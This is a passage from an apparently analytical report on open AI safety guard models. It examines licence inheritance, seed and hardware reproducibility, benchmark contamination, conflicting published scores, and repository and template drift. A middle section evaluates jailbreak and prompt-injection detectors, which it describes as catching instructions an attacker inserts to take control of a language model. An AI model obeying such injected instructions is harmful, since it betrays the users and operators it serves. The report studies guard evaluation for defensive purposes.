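They conclude that the restriction sacrifices almost no performance, because the extra data raised the main score by only 0.005 and increased false alarms. But they made only one comparison, with one random seed, on the neural network that needs the least compute, and they warn readers not to rely on the size of the differences.

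Even the direction of the effect seems uncertain, given other figures in the paper. TextCNN scores 0.451 on the balanced set in the main results and 0.422 here, although both are supposed to come from the same recipe. The gap is unexplained and about six times the effect of the extra data. The false-positive rates, 20.8% and 16.7%, also differ by more than the extra data changed them. The gain on self-harm is doubtful too, because turning off the label corrections, which mostly concern personal data, raised the self-harm score by 0.049. The experiment does make a large loss from commercial-only training unlikely for this small network. A larger student might make better use of the extra 22,000 prompts, and a few runs of DistilBERT with different seeds would test this with little compute.

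### Three sets of terms for one guard

A guard model is subject to the licences of both its training datasets and its base model. Companies such as OpenAI also restrict how customers may use their models' outputs. All three restrictions apply to GuardReasoner, a family of guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GuardReasoner* (2025) announced the release of the training data, code and weights.

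The 1-billion-parameter version is built on Meta's Llama 3.2, whose community licence permits commercial use by all but the largest companies. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". GuardReasoner-1B's name doesn't begin with "Llama", and in February 2025 the model's repository contained no separate licence file.

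The training data also carries restrictions, because just under a quarter of its 127,544 examples come from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which are under a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use. The law is unsettled on whether that condition extends to a model trained on the data. If the weights don't count as an adaptation of the texts, a company could argue that the condition applies only to the dataset.

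GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the training examples, and most of the prompts come from WildGuardMix, which contains text and labels from GPT-4. OpenAI's terms have barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. A free guard might count as a competitor, since OpenAI offers a moderation service and its own open-weight guards. But those terms are a contract with OpenAI's customers, so they may not bind someone who only downloads the dataset.

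The guard's download page gives little help with any of this to a company that wants to use the model. The February 2025 version of the *GuardReasoner-1B* page on Hugging Face lists the licence only as "other".

The same questions arise for the "commercial" data in the distillation recipe. Cruz Filho and colleagues classify WildGuardMix as commercially usable because its licence allows it, but they don't discuss the GPT-4 text it contains. Their licence table also omits the teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B. Its Llama 3.1 Community License extends the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs, so a published student model might need "Llama" at the start of its name. A teacher with a permissive licence, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, would avoid this problem.

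### Missing licences on model hubs

Licence information often disappears between a dataset and the software that depends on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. One popular text-encoding model is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

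In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. In 37.5% of the others, at least one type of licence was dropped between the dataset and the application. Permissive licences reached the application in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.7% for licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms.

These figures don't prove that thousands of developers broke the law, because Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, not the full legal texts. A label can change without a breach if the upstream terms don't apply to trained models. Popular datasets also appear in many chains, so a few account for much of the total. But the study probably misses many problems, because it could include only the roughly 7% of Hugging Face models whose developers declare their training data.

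Other counts also show large gaps in licensing. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found no licence information for 188,976 of 317,133 models, about 60%. To find out which terms a guard model inherits, a user has to trace each of its sources, which is possible only if the developer names them.

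### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Even if a developer publishes everything and an outsider runs the same code on the same data, the new weights will usually differ from the original ones. One reason is the random seed. In a typical classifier, the seed determines the starting values of the newly added final layer and the order of the training examples. Order matters because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

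Using the same seed doesn't always reproduce a training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. Standard data-loading programs also change the order of the examples when the number of processors changes.

Hardware arithmetic is another cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001. Graphics processors split each sum among thousands of units and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on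 the hardware, so two machines can round differently.

The differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting parameters led to a very different final model.

Developers can prevent all of this if they control every step. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware, computes each random number from the seed and a position, and keeps the sequence of training data the same for any number of machines. They used it to train Open-1B, a general language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun a training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. Rerunning all the steps on one machine would take too long, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few.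 *CertiSum* (2026) achieves bit-identical training across AMD and NVIDIA processors with a 4-bit number format, often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

A small guard should be easier to reproduce exactly than Open-1B. Fine-tuning starts from a published base model and can finish within hours, so one person could repeat the whole run. If the resulting weights matched the published ones, that would prove that the published data and code produced them, with no hidden examples. No guard developer seems to have offered exact reproducibility yet.

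### Disagreement between equally accurate guards

Without identical weights, the practical question is how often the original and the rebuilt guard reach different verdicts. Accuracy sets an upper limit. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two guards disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If guard A is wrong on a share *e*_A of items, guard B on a share *e*_B, and both on a share *s*, they disagree on

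d = e_A + e_B − 2s.

For two guards that are each 90% accurate, the formula gives these results.

| Items that both get wrong | Items on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| 10% (identical mistakes) | 0% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 18% |
| 0% (no shared mistakes) | 20% |

In 2024, Gomez and colleagues measured how often retrained versions of a toxicity classifier agree. They chose ToxiGen-RoBERTa, the most accurate of eight popular classifiers in their tests, and retrained this public model 40 times on its public dataset, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that matched the original's accuracy within a statistical margin. Across four test sets, two of these versions disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, and the 35 versions did not all agree on 34.2% of texts.

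They repeated the experiment with a second classifier, kept 16 versions, and found 6.9% and 23.9%. The first figure in each pair is the better guide to a single rebuild. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may come from having 35 versions in one experiment and 16 in the other, since a conflict is more likely among more versions.

Later work on other language tasks found a similar pattern. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the encoder RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. The table compares three of their yes/no tasks with ToxiGen-RoBERTa on its own test set. The maximum is how much the models would disagree if they never made the same mistake.

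| Task | Accuracy | Maximum disagreement | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Does a passage support a "yes"? | 85.1% | 29.9% | 5.2% |
| Is this text toxic? (ToxiGen-RoBERTa) | 83.4% | 33.2% | 6.8% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 63.2% | 20.9% |

In every row, the models disagree far less than they could, because they share most of their mistakes. For the toxicity classifier, the formula implies that about four-fifths of one version's errors also appear in another. A rebuilt guard is therefore likely to be much closer to the original than its accuracy alone guarantees.

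A disagreement rate of 7% would still matter to the people whose posts a platform removes. The rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because Gomez and colleagues mostly tested difficult texts, while many everyday messages are plainly harmless. But the conflicting verdicts aren't spread evenly. With ToxiGen-RoBERTa, they affected about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men.

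Seeds can also change an overall score. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five chat models with the same base, data and settings had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. Part of that range came from randomness in the models' replies, which doesn't affect a guard that answers in one pass. Na's three versions of LeanGuard, by comparison, had nearly equal scores. Still, if a developer publishes the result of only one training run, users can't judge how much of the score was due to luck.

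### Attempts to retrain guards

WildGuard is an obvious candidate for an independent rebuild. Ai2, the research institute that developed it, published both the model and its dataset. Rao and colleagues found small differences when they tried several base models, and they attributed WildGuard's performance mainly to the data.

Later results support them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which uses a different base model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and a different training method. It averages an F1 of 88.87 over three seeds on WildGuard's test set when trained on WildGuardMix, almost identical to the original's 88.9. The same design scores 82.91 when trained on Aegis 2.0 and 73.80 when trained on ToxicChat. The choice of dataset therefore changes the result by up to 15 points, far more than replacing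 both the base model and the method does.

LR-Guard reproduces WildGuard's score, but its developers were trying to build a better guard and didn't test whether the two make the same decisions, so behavioural reproducibility is unproven. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) doesn't prove it either. It compares Mistral-7B, from the same family as WildGuard's base, with a 300-million-parameter model on data from WildGuard and ToxicChat to find out how much a larger model helps. The researchers continued with the smaller model.

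A guard trained on public data can also match the scores of guards whose training data is secret. *Aegis2.0* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on NVIDIA's open dataset, outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta built on the same base with unreleased data. The two guards may well disagree on individual cases, because they learned from different labels and policies.

NVIDIA's data has made guards cheap to build. In June 2026, SupraLabs trained a new guard, rather than a copy of an existing one, from scratch on two graphics processors from a free online service. The guard has only 18 million parameters, and SupraLabs' *SupraSafety-18M* (2026) reports 81.2% accuracy on held-out data.

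The AI company Prem compared its small guard, MiniGuard, with a larger one from NVIDIA, and a benchmark made the two look closer than they did on data from real use. MiniGuard has 0.6 billion parameters, against 8 billion for NVIDIA's guard. Prem released a safety dataset with MiniGuard, and NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* names the larger guard's base model and synthetic dataset. According to Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1*, MiniGuard reaches 99.5% of the larger guard's accuracy on the benchmark. On data from real use, Prem's model card, *MiniGuard v0.1*, puts its macro-F1 at 92.3% of the larger guard's, or 91.1% for a compressed copy.

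The card also compares versions of MiniGuard. Averaging the weights of three checkpoints barely changed macro-F1 on NVIDIA's test set, from 89.3 to 89.2, but on data from real use it raised MiniGuard's score from 87.2% to 92.3% of the NVIDIA guard's. A rebuilt guard could therefore match the original's published score and still perform noticeably better or worse on an operator's own traffic.

The experiment by Gomez and colleagues is still the closest to a true test of behavioural reproducibility, although ToxiGen-RoBERTa is an older and simpler type of classifier. Two retrained versions agreed on 93.2% of its test set. That may count as "nearly all inputs" for a researcher studying how such classifiers behave, but probably not for an operator who needs a replacement that treats users the same way.

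Their method would also work for a current guard. GuardReasoner-1B would suit it well because its developers uploaded the training settings and logs along with the weights. An outsider could retrain it five times with different seeds, then compare the new versions with one another and with the original. If the original disagrees with the new versions about as often as they disagree with one another, the seed is enough to explain the difference. If it disagrees much more often, the release is probably missing something that shaped the original.

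## What do published scores show when the training data is unknown?

Most operators compare guards by their published scores rather than retraining them. These scores are a fair guide to performance on new content only if the training data contained no test examples or close copies of them. Such overlap, called contamination, lets a guard score well by memorizing answers, and outsiders can't rule it out when the developer keeps the training data private. Even without contamination, two published scores for the same guard can differ widely because the testers chose different settings.

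### How test examples get into training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precaution that fails to stop it. In direct contamination, the test item itself reaches the training data in some form. The criterion is whether keeping the test private would have prevented the leak, so translations and paraphrases count as well as exact copies.

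Test items easily end up in training data when developers merge many public datasets and one of them includes another's test set. This happened to Górski and colleagues, whose corpus contained nearly all of a Polish benchmark. Overlap also occurs when somebody builds a new test from text that guards have already trained on. For their comparison of 14 guards, Harsh and colleagues started with 27,186 exchanges from BeaverTails. The first version of that dataset has only 30,207, so they can't have used only a small held-out part. One of the 14 guards, GuardReasoner, had trained on BeaverTails. It caught 82% of the harmful BeaverTails items and 40% of those from the benchmark's largest source, but ten other guards also did better on BeaverTails, so those items may be easier.

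Overlap between training and test data is harder to notice when the test prompts are translated. PolyGuard's test prompts are partly translations of WildGuardMix, so a guard that trained on the English originals has already learned the answers to some of them. Training on paraphrases of test items can help a model just as much. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items. HaloGuard may be an example among guards, because its training data seems to include thousands of variants of prompts from XSTest, a public test.

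Keeping the test private doesn't help when the training and test examples come from the same source. In Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), a language model wrote prompts and replies for lists of topics and harm types, and the developers added 14,000 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They selected 15,000 examples from this pool for human raters to label, and used 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing. The selection method removed near-duplicates, so few test items should have close copies in the training set. But both sets share the same topics, writing style and labelling rules, which an operator's traffic won't have.

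Angulo and colleagues describe overlap between training and test data as "distributional" when the training data has the same patterns as the test but contains none of its items. They call the overlap "derivative" when the training data contains the test's source material. For example, a private test based on Anthropic's prompts would favour the many guards trained on those prompts.

Scores can rise noticeably when training and test data share a source. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fomin of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The study used AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Splitting the same datasets into training and test parts raised AUROC by up to 8.4 points compared with testing on a dataset left entirely out of training.

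ShieldGemma's results show no obvious advantage from testing on Google's own prompts. Its 9-billion-parameter version beat WildGuard by 4.9 F1 points on those prompts and by 10.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, but trailed it by 1.4 on ToxicChat.

### Checks that need the training set

A developer can find exact copies by comparing hashes of the training and test texts. A program can find near-duplicates by breaking each text into short word sequences, or converting it into numbers that represent its meaning, and flagging any pair whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. A translated prompt shares almost no word sequences with the original, so only a comparison of meanings is likely to find it.

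Both methods compare the training data with the test set, and an outsider usually has only the test set. Suppose two teams train the same guard, one with a hundred test prompts in its training data and one without. Both would release files of the same size and format, and neither would list the training examples. If a developer says it held out the tests, outsiders have to trust that it is honest and that it searched its training data thoroughly for test prompts.

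The effect on a score depends on how much of the test leaked. Let *c* be the share of test items that the guard memorised, and *a* its accuracy on the others. If it answers all memorised items correctly, its published accuracy is

S = c + (1 − c)a, so a = (S − c) / (1 − c).

For a published accuracy of 92%, the formula gives these results.

| Share of the test memorised | Accuracy on the other items |
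|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% |

A few leaked prompts barely change a guard's score, though they could reverse the order of two guards that are a point apart. If almost all of a test leaked, a guard's score on it is weak evidence of how well the guard handles new content. Users who don't know *c* can't tell which row applies. A score above the ceiling set by the test's label noise would be a warning sign of leakage, but most scores are below that ceiling.

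Angulo and colleagues propose that developers publish a contamination record with each score, in which "unknown" is a valid entry. They also had two outside coders check 41 documents that report AI test results. None addressed every type of contamination in the team's classification. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the more detailed counts are uncertain.

### Statistical detectors

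Some researchers try to detect contamination from the model alone. Most of their methods assume that a language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. One method averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. Another uses only the least probable tokens, because a text the model hasn't trained on should contain some words to which it assigns a low probability. A more demanding method compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

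Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten contamination detectors on models that solve mathematics and science problems. They randomly split each of six benchmarks in half and trained a model on one half of each, with worked answers. This contamination raised the model's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. They then measured how well the detectors could tell the two halves apart. Several simple detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.73, and the best, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 0.89.

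The detectors became less accurate after the researchers trained the contaminated model further by reinforcement learning on clean questions. The model still benefited from the contamination, scoring 45.6%, against 40.5% for one that had the same training without contamination. When the researchers instead contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last training step, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. That model had also become more confident on the half of the benchmark it hadn't seen, so its confidence no longer distinguished that half from the half it had seen.

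These figures may not carry over to guards, and there are reasons to expect worse results. A generative guard usually learns to predict the verdict, not the prompt, so training may hardly change the probability it assigns to the prompt's words. The detector could use the probability of the verdict instead, but any good guard assigns a high probability to the correct verdict on an obviously harmful prompt, whether or not that prompt was in its training data. Encoder guards don't predict the next token, so methods based on token probabilities don't apply to them directly.

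Outsiders may also lack a comparison group. Wang and colleagues knew which half of each benchmark their model had been trained on. If a guard's developer included an entire public test in the training data, there is no unused half, and an outsider would have to write new items that closely resemble the old ones. A strong positive result from a detector would justify asking the developer questions, but a negative result is poor evidence that the guard wasn't trained on the test.

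### The GuardNet comparison

Another approach is to compare a guard's scores on familiar and new material. Neves and colleagues did this with GuardNet, three small neural networks with 47 million parameters in total. GuardNet detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions to take control of a language model. The rival classifiers included protectai-v2, a widely used injection detector with 184 million parameters.

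| Classifier | F1, 50 generated items | F1, 200 JBB-Behaviors prompts | AUROC, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| protectai-v2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| GuardNet, final version | 0.923 | 0.714 | 0.747 |

Neves and colleagues treat the drop from 1.000 to 0.000 as evidence that protectai-v2 memorised public attacks. Memorisation may have contributed, but the study's design can't establish that it did.

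Overlap between the 50 test items and protectai-v2's training data could explain its perfect score, but that overlap is an assumption. A language model wrote the items, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have reproduced known attack patterns, but they don't report comparing the items with the training data. The set is also so small that a detector with a 6% error rate on such items would still get all 50 right about once in 22 attempts.

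The second test, JBB-Behaviors, also measures a different skill. It contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics. A plainly worded harmful request isn't an injection, because it doesn't try to override anyone's instructions. At the reported setting, protectai-v2 flagged almost none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. That result would make a moderation guard useless, but an injection detector may be right to let such requests through.

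The F1 of zero for protectai-v2 probably comes from a fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues describe each F1 in this comparison as the best that any threshold could achieve. A classifier that flags all 200 prompts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667, so protectai-v2 could have scored at least that with a low enough threshold. Its AUROC of 0.600 shows that it ranked harmful requests slightly above harmless ones. Two other models in the comparison also score below 0.667, so the ranking seems to mix tuned and untuned results.

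GuardNet's score fell by 0.21 between the two tests, even though its developers knew what it had trained on. Part of the fall comes from their choice of threshold. On the 50 generated items, GuardNet had an F1 of 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. The 0.92 appears to benefit from tuning the threshold on the final test set, which Neves and colleagues warn against. On JBB-Behaviors, GuardNet's best F1 is only 0.047 above the result of flagging everything, and at that score it wrongly flags 53% of the harmless prompts.

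A fairer experiment would use injections written after protectai-v2's release, similar in kind and difficulty to the older ones, and set every threshold on separate data. A drop in the score could still be due to changes in attackers' methods, but not to a difference in task or threshold.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that ten guards all scored lower on unpublished prompts than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The unpublished prompts were also of a different kind, so the lower scores don't prove that the guards had been trained on the public prompts.

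### Different scores for the same guard

WildGuard has an F1 of 84.4 out of 100 on BeaverTails in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and 96.4 in the study by Harsh and colleagues. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of test items. Harsh and colleagues kept 11,553 BeaverTails items, all labelled unsafe. With no safe items, a guard can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is automatically 1. WildGuard's recall was 0.931, which gives

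F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.931 / (1 + 0.931) = 0.964.

A program that flagged every text would have scored 1.000. Alibaba's researchers used BeaverTails to test guards on both safe and unsafe chatbot replies. If WildGuard had the same recall in that test, a precision of 0.77 would account for the whole difference. Its recall may have differed, because Harsh and colleagues also removed several harm categories and tested the guards only on prompts.

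Removing categories from a benchmark can have a large effect on scores. The Qwen3Guard report gives the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma an F1 of 60.6 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Harsh and colleagues give the 2-billion-parameter version 89.8, but they kept only 103 of the 400 prompts after excluding copyright, cybercrime, illegal activity and misinformation. ShieldGemma targets sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content, so many of the excluded prompts were outside its main task. The smaller model's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it is the better guard.

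Qwen3Guard's scores depend most on how its labels are mapped to safe or unsafe. Its developers report results under two mappings for the 8-billion-parameter version, using the same weights. On ToxicChat, the F1 is 68.9 when the label "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.8 when it counts as safe. On the first Aegis dataset, counting it as unsafe gives the higher score, 91.4 compared with 76.0.

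The developers then chose the better mapping for each test when they calculated Qwen3Guard's average on seven sets of English prompts.

| Guard | Average F1 on the seven sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mapping for each set | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" always safe | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" always unsafe | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 |

An operator who doesn't know the right answers in advance has to choose one mapping. If either mapping is used throughout, Qwen3Guard drops from first place to second, behind PolyGuard. The report discloses its choice of mappings in a note below its results, but a reader who sees only the average would miss it.

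Thresholds cause a similar problem. *ShieldGemma* reports each model's F1 score at whichever threshold works best on the test itself, while WildGuard returns only a yes or no and so has no threshold to adjust. The Qwen3Guard report lists the same scores as Google's paper, to the last digit, for WildGuard and two sizes of ShieldGemma on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. This suggests that Alibaba's researchers reused earlier results. If so, two papers that agree on a guard's score may describe a single experiment, and the ShieldGemma scores have an advantage over fixed-threshold scores in the same table.

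### Independent benchmarks

Outside testers can remove some of these differences by running many guards under the same conditions. Harsh and colleagues did so, as did the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

| | Harsh and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Backing | The AI company Domyn employs all three researchers | Partnership with NVIDIA |
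| Backer's guards in the test | None | Four, some in several configurations |
| Material | 79,331 items from four public datasets | 7,232 prompts from three public datasets |
| Held constant | Test items, temperature of 0, binary labels | Test items, temperature of 0 where adjustable, binary labels |
| Varied between guards | Prompt format, and the way the researchers converted outputs to binary labels | Prompt format, output limit, and the source of the policy |

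About 85% of the items in the study by Harsh and colleagues, including every safe item, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. The researchers labelled a text from this collection unsafe if Perspective API scored it above 0.5, and didn't have people judge it. The benchmark therefore largely measures agreement with another classifier, so its larger number of items doesn't make its results more general.

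Each text in RealToxicityPrompts has an opening and a continuation, and its label is based on the average of their toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues state that they evaluated only prompts. If the guards received only the opening, they lacked half of the information behind the label, so some apparent mistakes were unavoidable.

The researchers also tried other cut-offs for the toxicity labels. The ranking of the leading guards by recall stayed stable but the ranking by F1 did not, although the researchers concluded that the ranking is stable. When texts with a toxicity score above 0.3 count as unsafe, Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 of the 14 guards, at 0.819. At a cut-off of 0.7, its F1 is 0.494 and it ranks tenth, behind Llama Guard 4. Its verdicts are the same at both cut-offs, but many of the texts it flags have moderate toxicity scores, so the higher cut-off turns those flags into false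 alarms.

Artificial Analysis used WildGuardMix's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. It calls the analysis independent, but the word "partnership" does not make clear what NVIDIA contributed or paid. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and policies, so others can repeat much of the work. Its average gives each dataset equal weight. XSTest has 450 prompts and ToxicChat has 5,083, so one XSTest prompt counts roughly 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

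Running each guard as its developer recommends is reasonable, but it means the guards are tested under different conditions. Meta's guards and two of NVIDIA's used their built-in templates, while NVIDIA's other two used the company's published prompt templates. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy that permits, for example, a romance scene between consenting adults. If a dataset's annotators labelled such requests harmful, the guard would lose points for following the policy correctly. Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a single guideline headed "No Dangerous Content", which also covered fraud, hate and privacy. In Google's own tests, ShieldGemma scored each type of harm separately and Google used the highest probability, so the two sets of ShieldGemma results aren't directly comparable.

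Neither benchmark rules out contamination, because all the datasets are public. Artificial Analysis, for instance, tests WildGuard on prompts from the project that produced WildGuard's training data. Other developers may have trained their guards on any of the three datasets without disclosing it. Fixed settings make a comparison fairer only if no guard gained an advantage from its training.

In October 2026, the software company Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares a new type of classifier called Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and speed. The three people credited with the article write for Red Hat's developer site, so the company both ran the comparison and supplied the guardrails in it.

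TypeSafe's Jev is a decision model, a type of model that offers fast, cheap classification. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that people often use the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A comparison between Jev and a guardrail could therefore favour whichever product has the better default threshold. To prevent this, testers can tune both thresholds on separate data and report recall at the same false-positive rate.

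Operators can also run such tests themselves. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes how to use the EvalHub tool to test a guardrail configuration on popular risk datasets. This would show how a guard performs with the operator's own template, threshold and label mapping. But popular datasets are the most likely to be in a guard's training data, so the operator still needs to test on a sample of its own traffic.

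## Does the same model name always give the same verdict?

Two guards with the same model name can give different verdicts. The publisher can replace the files behind the name, and operators with identical weights can load them with different software or prompt them differently. A test result therefore describes only the weights, software and prompting used in that test, and the model name alone doesn't identify these.

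### Names and revision hashes

A repository on Hugging Face is a series of saved states, called commits. Each commit has a revision hash, a 40-character code computed from the files, the description of the change and the previous commit's hash, so changing one letter in any file produces a new hash. Loading a model by its repository name downloads the newest commit unless the user specifies another. The sample code in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* loads the guard by name alone, so two servers that download it in different months could get different files. Passing the hash as the "revision" argument pins the download to one commit. If the publisher deletes the repository, the hash can no longer be used to download the guard, so an operator who may need it later should keep a copy.

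A new commit hash alone doesn't show whether the weights changed. Each large file also has its own fingerprint, so comparing the weight file's fingerprint in two commits shows whether it changed. This check seems worthwhile for Prompt Guard 86M. Meta's repository currently has one weight file, which should take up about 1.1 gigabytes (279 million parameters at four bytes each), but the record lists 2.2 gigabytes of storage used. The rest could be an earlier set of weights or a copy in another format.

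### The commit histories of two guards

Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists 20 commits for Meta's guard up to spring 2025. Twelve of them update the README, which contains the model card. No commit message mentions replacing the weights after the first upload, but two later commits could affect verdicts. One added a prompt template "with new categories", and the other updated the configuration file. The messages are too short to replace a changelog, and none explains what changed in the configuration.

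According to Protect AI's *nvidia / Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0*, NVIDIA uploaded the weights for its first Aegis guard three times, deleting the existing copy before each re-upload. The three uploads may or may not be identical. A later commit has the message "Fix to the prompt template", so anyone who copied the earlier template may still be using the faulty one. The weights are an adapter, a small set of changes to the original Llama Guard, so pinning this guard takes two hashes, one for each repository.

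Even the README can matter for guards like this one, because it contains the prompt that users copy. *Model training prompt template*, a change by Shaonag to the card of a sister model, added the prompt that NVIDIA had used in training. The code O8 means profanity in that prompt, but the usage example further down the same card uses O8 for hate and O12 for profanity. An operator who follows the example and looks up the codes in the training prompt would label hate speech as profanity.

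Template changes can be hard to assess even when the publisher discloses them. In *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser and README example*, mrutkows at IBM removed 20 lines from the files of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and added 19 to make the template work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, but the resulting prompt may be the same as before. In *template-format*, pcuenq changed a single line for Llama Guard 2, but configuration files usually store a whole template as one long line, so the line count doesn't show how much changed.

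### Llama Guard from release to release

Moving to a new generation of a guard model is a bigger change than updating a repository. The table covers the text versions of Llama Guard and the latest release, which also handles images.

| Release | Base model | Categories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (December 2023) | Llama 2 7B | 6, coded O1 to O6 | English |
| Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) | Llama 3 8B | 11, coded S1 to S11 | English |
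| Llama Guard 3 8B (July 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 14, coded S1 to S14 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (September 2024) | Llama 3.2 1B | 13, coded S1 to S13 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (April 2025) | Llama 4 Scout, with parts removed | 14, coded S1 to S14 | Several |

The change from O to S codes is easy to notice, because old software won't recognise the new codes. The next change is more dangerous, because existing codes took on different meanings. In Llama Guard 2, Meta (2024) used S9 for hate and S10 for suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 inserted defamation as S5, which moved every later category up by one. If a platform sent everything coded S10 to its crisis team, the team would receive hate speech after the upgrade, and messages about suicide would be coded S11. The codes stayed the same in Llama Guard 4, although NVIDIA's card limits S14, abuse of code interpreters, to text.

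Old thresholds don't carry over either, because a different model can give the same prompt a different score. In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, the smaller Llama Guard 3 model raised more than twice as many false alarms as the larger one at default settings. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its Llama Guard wrapper returns no score at all, and it passes on any code it doesn't recognise without a description.

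Version numbers in model catalogues add to the confusion. Microsoft's catalogue lists both the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* as "Version: 3". NVIDIA has a guard whose name ends in "v3" but whose card gives the version as 1.0, and none of these numbers identifies a commit.

### Different verdicts from the same weights

The prompt template can greatly affect the verdict. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, to answer (A) to flag a prompt or (B) not to flag it. The model flagged 97% of the harmless prompts from XSTest. Rewording the instruction reduced that to 49%, and swapping the two letters reduced it to 33%, so many of the false alarms apparently came from a preference for answering "A". Random seeds barely changed the error rates of the models Hu tested. Guards are trained on a fixed template and may behave more consistently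 when they receive it, but an operator who changes the template loses that benefit.

Serving software sometimes changes a model's chat template without the user editing it. A user's post, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, reports that Ollama, a program for running models locally, received a much shorter template for Google's Gemma 4 than the one on the model's page. Gemma 4 is a general model, but if the same thing happened to a guard model whose template contains its category list, the prompt could lose the categories.

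A guard or its serving software can also drop text from the input by cutting off long messages. Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note was missing from the published documentation. If a guard that reasons before answering reaches its output limit too early, it gives no verdict, and the operator's software has to treat the missing answer as safe, unsafe or an error.

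Another setting is the temperature. Cloudflare's documentation for its hosted Llama Guard 3 8B gives a default of 0.6. Suppose the guard assigns a borderline prompt a 40% probability of "unsafe" and 60% of "safe". At a temperature of zero, it always answers "safe". At 0.6, the chance of "unsafe" is

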